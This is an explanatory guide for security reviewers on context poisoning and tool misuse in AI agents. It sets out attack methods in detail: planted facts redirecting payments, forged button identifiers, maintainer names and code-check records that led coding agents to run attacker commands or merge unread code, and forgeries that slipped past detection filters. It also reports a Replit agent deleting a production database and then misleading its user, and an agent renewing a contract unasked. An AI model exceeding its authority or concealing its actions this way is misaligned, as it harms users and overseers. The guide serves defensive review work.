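# Context poisoning and tool abuse in multi-turn AI agent sessions: how security reviewers find and trace them

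## What an agent session is, and what context poisoning and tool abuse mean

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (to search an inbox, query a database, run a command or make a payment) and read the results before choosing its next step. The context is all the text and other input that the model receives when it makes a decision. Context poisoning occurs when false or hostile content in the context influences later decisions. Tool abuse, which most security lists call tool misuse, occurs when an agent uses a tool it is allowed to call to do something its user or operator did not authorise. The two often occur in the same incident, where poisoned text enters early in a session and an unauthorised payment, deletion or message follows some steps later.

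Context poisoning and tool abuse both grew out of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, when most applications built on language models could only produce text. An attacker who slipped instructions into such an application got a bad answer. Against an agent, a prompt injection "can trigger an action", according to a Microsoft (2026) post on securing AI tools.

### The agent loop

An agent session is a series of turns, each of which begins when a user sends a message. Software assembles the context: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the definitions of the available tools, the user's request and any earlier history. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, executes the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer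 text. The turn ends when the model produces an answer instead of another call, and the user's next message starts a new turn that adds to the same history.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in compact notation. At round *k*, the model selects an action *a*ₖ based on the context *c*ₖ₋₁. If the action is a tool call, execution returns an observation *y*ₖ, and the context grows by the rule *c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, where τₖ is the trace of reasoning, calls and observations and ⊕ means "append". The rule removes nothing, so whatever arrives with the result of one call stays in the context for every later decision.

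Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice.

1. The agent searches the inbox for messages about the supplier. One of the results is an email from an outsider, with a line that gives new bank details for the supplier.
2. The agent looks up the invoice in the accounting system. The invoice is genuine and the amount is correct.
3. The agent calls the payment tool, with the amount from step 2 and the account number from step 1.

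The payment software has no reason to object at step 3. The agent has permission to pay, the call is well formed and the amount matches an open invoice. The attacker had no access to the payment tool or to the accounting system and needed none, because the account number had been sitting in the context for two decisions. (Some products replace a long history with a summary, which engineers call compaction, and some save notes to a memory that later sessions read. The bank details can survive either process in rewritten form.)

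Wen and colleagues measured how an attack's success rate varies with the round in which the planted text first appears. They ran undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read. In tasks of four tool calls, the attack succeeded in 60.53% of cases when the text arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth. In tasks of three calls, the rates were 40.26%, 35.00% and zero. The zeros are almost inevitable, because text that arrives with the last result has no later call to influence.

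Wen and colleagues attribute the rest to repetition, since the model processes the hostile text again at each decision and an early injection therefore gets more chances to work. That is probably part of the explanation. But if the chances were equal and independent, a 60% success rate over three remaining calls would imply about 46% over two and 27% over one, and the measured rates fall much faster than that. Perhaps an early injection arrives before the agent has settled on a plan, or the tasks with early injections were easier to attack. Some of the groups may also be tiny (5.88% equals one case in seventeen). The direction of the effect is believable, but the exact ratios shouldn't be relied on much.

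### Why the model can't be relied on to tell instructions from data

In the invoice case, the clerk's request and the outsider's email reach the model as parts of one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data and a careless program executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data by different processes. A language model has a single process, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, so it has no separate place for data that an engineer could secure.

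His example is a recruiting system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system can treat that sentence as an instruction even though the developer supplied the CV as data.

Models don't obey everything they read. Developers train them to rank the user's instructions above text found in documents, and mark outside content with delimiters. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks known to OpenAI against ChatGPT fail because the agent refuses. The same post reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was written as ordinary business correspondence about a restructuring, but included a passage assuring the assistant that it was authorised to look up and submit an employee's details. In testing, the email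 worked half the time with one particular user request. Ranking the user's instructions first is therefore a learned tendency, and how often it fails depends on the wording, the model and the task. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks. That argument is based on how current models work and isn't a proof, but no developer has guaranteed a complete fix that reviewers could rely on.

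Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker addresses the model through the user's channel, either as the user or with stolen access to the user's account. In indirect injection, someone who is neither the user nor the developer places instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email. The attacker needs no access to the system, because an innocent user triggers the attack with an ordinary request. Wen and colleagues point out that one attacker can plant instructions in many pages and reach many agents.

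The two forms are harder to tell apart in practice. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt filled in from the web address, and the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This text appears in the user's turn, although a marketing department wrote it. A reviewer who assumes the user wrote everything in that turn will miss this case.

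Wen and colleagues distinguish control-flow manipulation, where hostile text changes which tools the agent calls, from data-flow manipulation, where it changes the arguments. The invoice example is data-flow manipulation, because the clerk's agent called the right tools but got one argument wrong. The outsider's email contains a false fact but no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in documents would have had nothing to detect.

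### The definitions in use

Most of the vocabulary in security reports comes from two public catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which lists techniques for attacking AI systems and gives each an identifier. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and describes it as the work of more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The table condenses MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. For the OWASP entries, it condenses the short versions in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, and in a Microsoft post on its Copilot Studio product.

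| Entry | What it covers | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning (ATLAS) | Manipulating the context an agent's model uses, so that its answers or actions change persistently | The false bank details stay in the conversation |
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack (OWASP) | Redirecting the agent's goals or plan through injected instructions or poisoned content | Absent: the agent still pursues the clerk's goal |
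| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation (OWASP) | Harmful use of legitimate tools, through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool output | The payment tool sends money to the attacker's account |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning (OWASP) | Forged or misleading content, in the current context or in stored memory, that the agent later treats as true | The agent treats the new account number as a fact about the supplier |

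(Older material based on OWASP's release candidate has "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06.)

MITRE's ATLAS divides context poisoning by where the content stays. *Memory* covers changes that carry over into future chat sessions, and *Thread* covers instructions that persist for the rest of one conversation, which may span several sessions. In a shared Slack channel, one participant's hostile message can affect what an agent later does for the others. A related entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), covers the earlier step of placing content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. Sending the email with the false bank details would fall under AML.T0099, and the email's continued presence in the clerk's session would fall under AML.T0080.

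These entries overlap considerably. In EchoLeak, the best-known case, an email with hidden instructions caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send private data out of an organisation. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, classify it as goal hijack because the task changed from summarising a thread to sending its contents elsewhere. It would fit equally well under tool misuse, since the agent used functions it was allowed to use. Microsoft files its "Summarize with AI" case under two ATLAS entries, one for context poisoning and one for prompt injection.

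People at OWASP also differ on what they emphasize in ASI06. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry identifies the problem as persistence, where the system carries hostile content forward and keeps trusting it. Sotiropoulos includes the short-term context window, so on that reading ASI06 also covers text that causes harm two calls later within a single turn.

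Reviewers can assess a system without settling this. Context poisoning describes the state of the input, goal hijack describes what happened to the plan, and tool misuse describes what happened at the tool. One finding may fit two of these labels, as in the invoice case, or all three. A team that counts findings by label alone will count some incidents twice and may assign parts of the same incident to different owners.

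### Poisoning with no attacker

Engineers who build agents had earlier used "context poisoning" to mean a fault that no attacker causes. The model makes an error, such as giving a wrong file path or reporting a test result it never obtained, and the error enters the history. Later decisions rely on it, and each step that repeats it adds another copy, so the history eventually contains the claim several times without any evidence for it. Summaries can also introduce such errors, and two agents that check each other's notes can confirm each other's mistakes.

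Long histories cause problems even when they contain no specific false claim. AAIF's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain*, citing the writer Drew Breunig, says that long contexts "get bad before they get malicious", as tool results, history and conflicting material build up. Wen and colleagues found that baseline agents completed 44.46% of short tasks and 19.08% of long ones. They attribute the drop to clutter in the context, though long tasks are presumably also harder.

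An accident can do as much damage as an attack. Sotiropoulos lists a 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit in which an agent invented a maintenance task for itself and ran a command that deleted a production database. In both accidents and attacks, a tool call relies on a false statement in the context, so the reviewer searches for the statement's origin in the same way. The reviewer can consider whether anyone meant harm once the origin is known. If the reviewer closes the case early because there was no attacker, a later attacker could exploit the same weakness.

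### Sources, sinks and the path between them

Security engineers have long analysed ordinary programs by asking where untrusted input enters and which dangerous operations it can reach. OpenAI applies the same method to agents. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice case, the inbox is the source and the payment tool is the sink. Course slides from UT Austin list more of both for coding agents. The sources include emails, pull requests, web pages, software dependencies and stale files, and the sinks include the command shell, the file system, the network and cloud services. According to the slides, the problem at the source can be an accident as well as an attack.

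A tool that fetches web pages brings outside text into the context, and the address it requests can also carry private data out to whoever runs the site. This is why OpenAI counts following a link among the actions that can complete an attack.

OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to work, so software caps the refunds a customer can receive. The comparison puts the focus on what happens when someone fools the agent, rather than on whether anyone can. David C puts the upper bound on an injection's impact at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because an attacker working through a model has less control than one with direct access, but it is a sound starting point for deciding which tools to examine first.

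Reviewing a chatbot that only writes text is mostly a matter of reading its answers. An agent has already acted by the time it writes its answer, and an answer that looks normal can hide a bad action. The clerk's agent would report that it had paid the invoice, and nothing in that sentence would look wrong. In the Replit incident, by Sotiropoulos's account, the agent gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. These two cases don't show how often this happens. The reviewer needs to examine the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the context that preceded each call, because that is where the evidence is.

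The reviewer looks for a connection between outside input and a tool that can do harm, and can write it down as a route from any outside sender, through the inbox search, to the account number in a payment call. Neither end of the route is a finding by itself. Hostile email is a fairly small problem if the agent can only draft text for a person to check, though the draft may still mislead that person. A payment tool in an agent that reads nothing from outside is a matter for ordinary access control.

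## Mapping what enters the context and what each tool can do

Before looking for hostile text, a reviewer needs to list every input to the context and every tool, to know where the text could enter and what actions it could trigger. Pairing each input with each tool gives the possible routes from a source to a sink, and the hard part is deciding which routes to examine first.

### The two lists

For each input, the reviewer records who can write the text and how long it stays in the context. The system that delivers the text doesn't reliably show who wrote it. For example, a ticket database inside the company's network may hold mostly text typed by customers. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain content that an attacker controls, such as web search, email reading or memory retrieval. An inventory also needs to cover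 text that enters the context without a tool call, such as the user's own message, the system prompt, the tool definitions, summaries of earlier turns and any files the software loads at startup.

Memory, customer records and shared documents carry over into later sessions, so the reviewer also needs to know whose sessions will read them. A note that only one customer's sessions will read can do far less damage than one that every session reads.

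For each tool, the reviewer records the credentials it runs under, its effects and whether anyone can undo them. The credentials matter more than the tool's description, because a tool called "update delivery address" may run under an account that can change every field of every record. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns security managers that approving a familiar service doesn't mean approving everything it offers, because searching tickets, changing records, sending external messages and administering the service carry different risks. A "ticket system" may therefore need four entries on the reviewer's list. The list also goes out of date when an update gives a read-only connector a write action.

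To map an agent's effects, OpenAI suggests asking about the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. A refund tool with a limit of $200 per call and no limit on the number of calls has a maximum completed effect well above $200. Reading data also counts as an effect. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with independent approval required before anything is sent. The approval limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and the data could still leave by other routes.

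The list should also include each tool's purpose. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody assigned the agent to do that. A list of permissions alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

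The reviewer then marks each tool as a source if it returns text that an outsider may have written, a sink if it has a security-relevant effect, or both. Some agents have routines, called skills, that perform several operations in one call. If the log shows only the outer call, Cai and colleagues suggest labelling the whole skill conservatively, which probably means marking it as both.

### A customer-support agent

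In this invented example, an online shop's support agent reads customers' messages, web pages, its own memory and a knowledge base of articles written by staff. It can issue refunds, send email, edit customer records and write to memory. The shop keeps a single memory for all customers so that the agent can reuse what it learned from earlier cases.

| Tool | Credentials and limits | Effect | Can the shop undo it? | Mark |
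|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search knowledge base | Read-only account | Returns staff articles | Nothing to undo | Source |
| Fetch web page | No login; fixed list of courier and manufacturer sites | Returns page text, including forum posts | Nothing to undo | Source |
| Read memory | The agent's own store | Returns notes from earlier sessions | Nothing to undo | Source |
| Write memory | The agent's own store | Saves a note for later sessions | It can delete the note, but not what the agent did because of it | Sink |
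| Issue refund | The shop's payment account; $200 per call | Sends money | Only if the recipient pays it back | Sink |
| Send email | Support mailbox; any recipient | Sends text outside the shop | No | Sink |
| Edit customer record | Service account with access to all customers | Changes contact details and notes, then returns the record | Yes, from the change log | Both |

Customer messages have no line here because they arrive without a tool call. The record tool counts as both because it returns fields that customers filled in, such as delivery notes. The fetch tool is only a source because it can reach only a fixed list of sites, so the agent can't use it to send private data to an attacker's server in a web address.

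The four sources and four sinks form sixteen pairs. The next table ranks each pair from 1 (examine first) to 3 (examine last), with an example of what could go wrong. Text from customer records counts as customer messages, since the same people wrote it.

| | Issue refund | Send email | Edit record | Write memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | 1: false claim of a lost parcel | 1: another customer's details go to the sender | 2: a changed contact address | 1: an invented refund policy, saved for later |
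| Web pages | 2: forum post announces a false recall | 2: forum post asks for case details | 3: false product data copied into a record | 2: forum claim saved as fact |
| Memory | 1: the invented policy leads to refunds | 1: a saved address receives copies of replies | 2: a false note changes other customers' records | 3: an old false note copied into a new one |
| Knowledge base | 3: out-of-date refund limit | 3: wrong contact address | 3: wrong instructions for a field | 3: out-of-date article saved as a note |

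The ranking is based on how easily an outsider can write to the source and the maximum completed effect at the sink. Anyone can send the shop a message and try again with new wording if it fails. A forum post works only if the agent opens that page. Staff articles come last, although a false article would probably reach more sessions than any single message. They rank low on the assumption that only staff write them, which the reviewer should check. If staff paste in customers' answers or let the agent draft articles, the row moves up.

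Ranking the pairs one at a time can miss risks that come from combining tools. Record edits rank below refunds because the shop can restore the old values. But suppose the developers protect the email tool by letting it send only to the address on the customer's record. The agent can edit that address, so a hostile message could cause an edit and then an email without either call breaking a rule. The route from customer messages to record edits would then belong in group 1. OpenAI advises reviewing each capability both alone and in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out, or a command shell together with unrestricted network access.

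Whatever the agent writes to memory in one session, it can read in another. A reviewer who checks the tools one by one might miss this and pass the memory-writing tool as harmless, because it changes nothing outside the agent. For example, a customer's message in March might lead the agent to save a note that the shop refunds damaged goods without photographs. In April, the agent reads the note while serving someone else and pays a refund without asking for photographs. The table contains nine direct routes from customer messages, web pages or articles to refunds, email or records. The memory tools add nine more routes between the same endpoints, each of which takes two sessions.

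In a similar case from tests by Cai and colleagues, an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast on the first day. On the fourth day, a user asked for an operations report, and the agent retrieved the forecast and included it. The second session began with a legitimate memory lookup, so its log alone wouldn't show where the forecast came from.

Memory is no more trustworthy than the least trusted text that can cause a write to it, so it gets the same trust level as customer messages for refunds, email and record edits. Customer records can act as a second memory because notes the agent adds in one session reappear in later ones. Clearing the memory store would not remove those notes.

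### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Reviewers can compare their ranking with two published rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker may be able to make an agent with all three send the private data out. Willison defines these capabilities broadly. Untrusted content includes any text or image from an attacker that could reach the model, and external communication includes loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

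A single set of tools can give an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server could read private repositories and public issues, which an attacker can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed the private content.

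A rule against the trifecta is easy to enforce in software. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter on the permissions an agent receives. Under its example policy, if a proposed set of permissions includes reading the database, the filter removes external email and web requests. The paper's description of an agent with the full trifecta as "unconditionally exploitable" is too strong, since models refuse many attacks. Willison makes the more careful claim that models don't behave the same way every time, and that developers can't be confident a protection will always work.

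The support agent has the full trifecta because it reads customers' records and strangers' messages and can send email. The rule therefore rightly points to the email column. But suppose a customer falsely reports a lost parcel and adds text that looks like a warehouse note confirming the loss. The agent refunds $180. No private data has left the shop, so the trifecta doesn't cover this harm. Removing the email tool would break the trifecta but wouldn't stop the refund. In his series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and that attacks on agents with tools can do other, even worse things.

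Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adds changes of state. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

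A refund changes state, so the support agent has all three properties even without email. Removing [A] would mean accepting messages only from trusted people, which defeats the purpose of a support agent. Removing [B] would cut the agent off from payments and records. That leaves restricting [C], for example by having a person confirm refunds and outgoing email. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, which searches the web and holds private information, similarly asks a person to confirm any reservation or payment.

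Whether an agent with only two of the properties is safe depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram originally labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only systems that don't matter for the user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

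Under Ayzenberg's reply, the rule covers the false refund, since a payment system is plainly sensitive. But applying the rule then depends mostly on judging what counts as [B]. If every system where a change could do serious harm is sensitive, then any seriously harmful change already involves [B], and the rule amounts to requiring a check whenever untrusted input can lead to a consequential action. That's good advice, but the reviewer still has to decide which actions are consequential.

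Memory can defeat both rules. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start with an empty context window. The support agent might read a hostile message in a session with no access to payments and save a note. A later session could then read that note and issue a refund, with the note as the only outside text in its context. If the reviewer classes memory as trusted, neither session has all three properties. A permission filter based on the trifecta has the same gap, because one session can save private data and another can email it. Reviewers should count memory as untrustworthy whenever untrusted text could have led to a write. Filtering everything in the context by author, as Meta's hypothetical coding agent does, would also help, but only if the memory store records who wrote the original text.

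Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it has read stays in the context after the switch, so the agent must not be able to switch back. Meta also warns that people may confirm actions without reading them, and that its rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. An agent could accidentally refund the same order twice without any hostile input.

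Both rules apply to a whole agent or session, so neither can rank the sixteen pairs. They are more useful for checking the ranking, for instance when a reviewer has ranked email low because the tool only sends "routine replies".

### What source code shows that a diagram does not

A diagram of the support agent would probably show the system prompt as trusted text from the developers. But if the code that builds the prompt inserts the customer's display name so the agent can greet them, every customer writes a few words of the system prompt. The diagram might also show a limit check in front of the refund tool, while the code contains a retry job that, after a failed refund, calls the payment service directly. Both faults are in the runtime, the ordinary software around the model.

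*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes faults that let untrusted text reach the model in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to the shell, files, browser and messaging accounts. OpenClaw put the name of a working directory into its system prompt without sanitizing it, so a name with control characters could break the prompt's structure and add instructions. It also logged request headers that an attacker could control, and a model later read those logs. Few reviewers would think to list a folder name or a log as an input to the context.

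Zhang and colleagues organise their audit around questions that the runtime should settle before it acts:

- Is this text safe to place in trusted instructions?
- Is this value safe to pass to whatever executes it?
- Does this action stay inside its sandbox, path or size limit?
- Is this URL, log line or error message safe to emit?
- Is this caller allowed to use this function?

A reviewer can map both inputs and tools by working backwards through the code. To map the inputs, the reviewer starts at the function that builds the prompt and traces each piece of text to whoever can set it. To map a tool action, such as issuing a refund, the reviewer starts at the line that performs it, finds every function that can reach that line, and looks for a permission check on each route. The reviewer also confirms that each check runs before the action, since a later check can't prevent it. For example,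 a loader may run a skill's setup code before it asks for permission.

Zhang and colleagues automated part of this search in a tool called CLAWAUDIT, which scans source code without running the agent. They studied 229 OpenClaw security advisories published before April 1, 2026, and wrote rules for two existing scanners. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, and 30 for CodeQL, which queries a database built from the code. In tests on 217 later advisories, adding these rules to the standard ones raised Semgrep's detections from 47 (21.7%) to 145 (66.8%) and CodeQL's from 30 (13.8%) to 163 (75.1%).

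The scoring was generous because a scanner got credit for an advisory if it reported anything in a file that the fix later changed, even a different problem. This favors rules that produce many findings, as these do. On a June 2026 copy of OpenClaw, with 16,433 code files, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. A single reviewer checked 25 from each and judged 44 of the 50 to be false. The other six matched the rule's pattern, but that doesn't prove an attacker could exploit them.

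At that rate, a team would read about eight findings for each correct one. The real rate may be worse, because the sample drew on many rules, and the rules with the most findings produced no correct ones. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one that checks for a sandbox switched off by default. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with the narrow rules and combining the broad ones with further analysis.

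The study's counts are also inconsistent. The main text starts with 602 advisories, removes 130 with no recoverable fix and 26 with no code the scanners could read, and is left with 446. But the appendix reports recoverable fixes for only 365 of the 602, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The improvement is probably too large for this error to reverse, but the exact percentages are less reliable than they look. The study also tested only OpenClaw, although Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents.

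CLAWAUDIT is more useful for finding missing permission checks than for identifying what enters the context. Only three of the Semgrep rules and four of the CodeQL queries deal with prompts, memory or poisoned logs. Most of the others look for familiar software faults, such as access to files outside a permitted folder. The scanners also miss many faults that aren't visible in the code, such as a blocklist that looks complete but lacks an entry. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these cases and CodeQL 50%.

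CodeQL's standard queries can trace data through a program from source to sink, but 21 of its 104 standard security queries failed to finish on the OpenClaw code within four hours each, including those for command injection and request forgery. For now, reviewers have to read the code that builds the prompt and the code that checks permissions, then update the lists with what they find. In the shop's case, they list customers as authors of part of the system prompt and add a second entry for the refund tool, covering the retry job that skips the limit.

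## Checking retrieved documents and tool results

After listing the inputs and tools, the reviewer can look at what the source tools return. The agent may rely on a fetched page, email or record several calls after reading it. The shop's support agent might open a customer's record to see what a complaint is about, then take the refund amount from a delivery note in that record four calls later. The log entry for the refund would show the amount but not the delivery note.

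### Planted instructions and planted facts

Planted text can contain an instruction, such as one to email a case file to an outside address, or a false claim, such as a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. An agent that follows the instruction does something the user didn't ask for, while one that relies on the false claim does the user's task incorrectly.

Researchers don't agree on names for this. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists "malicious data injection" separately from indirect prompt injection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats its version as a category of indirect prompt injection. The ATLAS entry AML.T0099 covers both planted instructions and planted facts, so a finding that cites only this identifier doesn't show which one the reviewer found.

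Choi and colleagues define the difference precisely. They divide the context into instructions *I* and data, and divide the data into a trusted part *T* and an untrusted part *U*. The tool or agent generates trusted data itself, such as an email's ID. Outsiders can write untrusted data, such as the email's body. If *A* is the attacker's text and ∥ means "with this embedded", then:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ∥ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* ∥ *A*, (*T*, *U*))
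- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* ∥ *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* ∥ *A*, *U*))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker can write only in an untrusted field. The model behaves as if the attacker's text came from the user or developer in instruction injection, and from the tool itself in agent data injection.

The invoice email fits neither formula. An outsider put the bank details in the message body without disguising them, and the agent still relied on them. Planted facts therefore include more than agent data injection, and a reviewer needs to look for both undisguised and forged ones.

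### Forged names, buttons and records

A tool result usually mixes trusted and untrusted fields in one piece of text, separated by quotation marks, brackets or line breaks. In agent data injection, the attacker fills an untrusted field with text that resembles the start of a new record. If that field is the body of an email, a language model may treat the result as two emails, the second from a sender the attacker chose, whereas a conventional parser follows exact rules and still finds one email with an odd body.

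The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Programmers normally prevent this kind of confusion by escaping special characters, which makes a parser treat them as ordinary text. Forgeries that used escaped quotation marks still succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of cases.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products in general use:

| What the attacker forged | What the user had asked for | What the agent did | Vulnerable products |
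|---|---|---|---|
| A button's identifier, inside a product review | A summary of the reviews | Clicked "Buy Now" while trying to open more of a review | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| A maintainer's name and role, inside a GitHub comment | The maintainer's fix for an error | Ran the attacker's command on the developer's computer | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| The record of a completed code check, inside the description of a pull request | A review of the change, and a merge if it looked good | Merged malicious code that it had never read | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

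In the GitHub comment attack, the user sensibly asked only for the maintainer's fix, and the agents generally refused commands from strangers. The attack succeeded because the maintainer's name was part of the text that the attacker could imitate. The comment contained a command, so instruction and fact aren't fully separate here, but the false part was the authorship.

In the pull request attack, the agent never called the tool that fetches the code. The description already contained what looked like that call and its harmless result. The software's own log would therefore lack a call that the agent's reasoning relied on, which is something a reviewer can look for. (Someone who can edit the stored history could forge such an entry directly.)

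The click attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, because Atlas gave each button a random identifier that the attacker couldn't predict. The vulnerable browser agents numbered buttons in order. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper appeared. The paper doesn't report any fixes.

### Why approval prompts gave users too little to judge by

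Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents asked the user before acting. Claude in Chrome's prompt showed the website but not the button or the reason for clicking it, so a user who wanted the reviews summarised could not tell a click on "Next Page" from a purchase.

Claude Code's prompt for the false fix made matters worse by including a reason, which was that the command would install a package suggested by the maintainer. The model had written this after misreading the comment, so the prompt repeated the attacker's claim in the agent's own words. The prompt before the merge showed only the command and the pull request number, not the code. A developer could have caught the attack by opening the pull request separately, but the developer had given that work to the agent.

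Choi and colleagues infer from the prompts that users would probably approve. They didn't report a test with users, so nobody knows how often a careful developer would have stopped. For a review, though, the wording of the prompts is enough to show that a logged approval doesn't prove the user knew what they were approving. The reviewer needs to see what the prompt displayed and whether any of it came from outside the model.

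### How often forged data worked

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside any agent, on 157 cases. The models dated from late 2025 or slightly earlier. On JSON, a common data format, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, depending on the model. Forgeries that formed a complete record worked much better than those with stray fields, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of attempts. On simplified web pages, the range was 33.3% to 100%. The web figures are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only fifteen attacks per model, too few to rank the models reliably on web pages.

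They then tested GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo, using 108 new data injection attacks and the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injection attacks. Without added defences, the data attacks succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for the instruction attacks.

The gap is real, but it probably overstates how well the model resists instructions. AgentDojo dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train models against attacks of that type, whereas the 108 forgeries were new. The business-style email that OpenAI described also contained an instruction, and it worked half the time.

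Filters that look for instructions did not detect forged data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. A second tool, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to check whether each action fits the user's request. It passed 94 of the 108 forgeries, which makes sense because the actions did fit the request. It sent the other 14 to a person, but its stated reason was correct in only one case.

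Random labels on field names reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most attacks that still worked had added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history, and the agent included it in the total. Only the strictest defence, which tracks where every value came from, stopped all 108 attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

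The attacker must also know the format in which the agent presents data to its model. For browser buttons and GitHub comments, an attacker can learn the format by running the product or reading its source code. Vendors assemble the record of tool calls on their own servers, so Choi and colleagues had to extract that format from the models. This can fail, so a forged code check is harder to carry out than a forged author.

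### Position, wording and turn limits

A reviewer with hundreds of tool results might want to know which ones to read first. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested where in a task a planted instruction does the most damage. The study used 20 invented office tasks, such as finding a report or checking permissions, and ran 460 trials on two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task had an expected sequence of three tools. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a tool that takes actions.

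These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials at each position:

| Tool whose result held the instruction | Attack succeeded | Agent saw it but didn't comply | Agent finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 (60%) | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 (20%) | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 (10%) | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the drop after the first position happened because the agent often answered the user after one call and never opened the poisoned result, not because of the model's judgement. Among trials where the agent saw the instruction, the success rates were about 67%, 57% and 29% for the first three positions, and the last two rates are based on only seven trials each. Rashidi identified these trials only approximately, by counting the agent's calls without checking which tools it called. One of the two successes at the third position came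 from an agent that called the third tool first.

The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weak evidence about deep injections, since no task needed more than three tools. Wen and colleagues also found that early injections work better, but they grouped cases by when the planted text arrived, so agents finishing before it arrived can't explain their result.

Rashidi points out that cleaning only the first tool result would have covered 67% of the successful attacks (12 of 18). That figure depends on the tasks being short and on each position having the same number of attacks. In a longer task, a real attacker who can write to the second source would get past this check whenever the agent read that source. Reviewers can reasonably start with the first result, but they need to read the later ones too.

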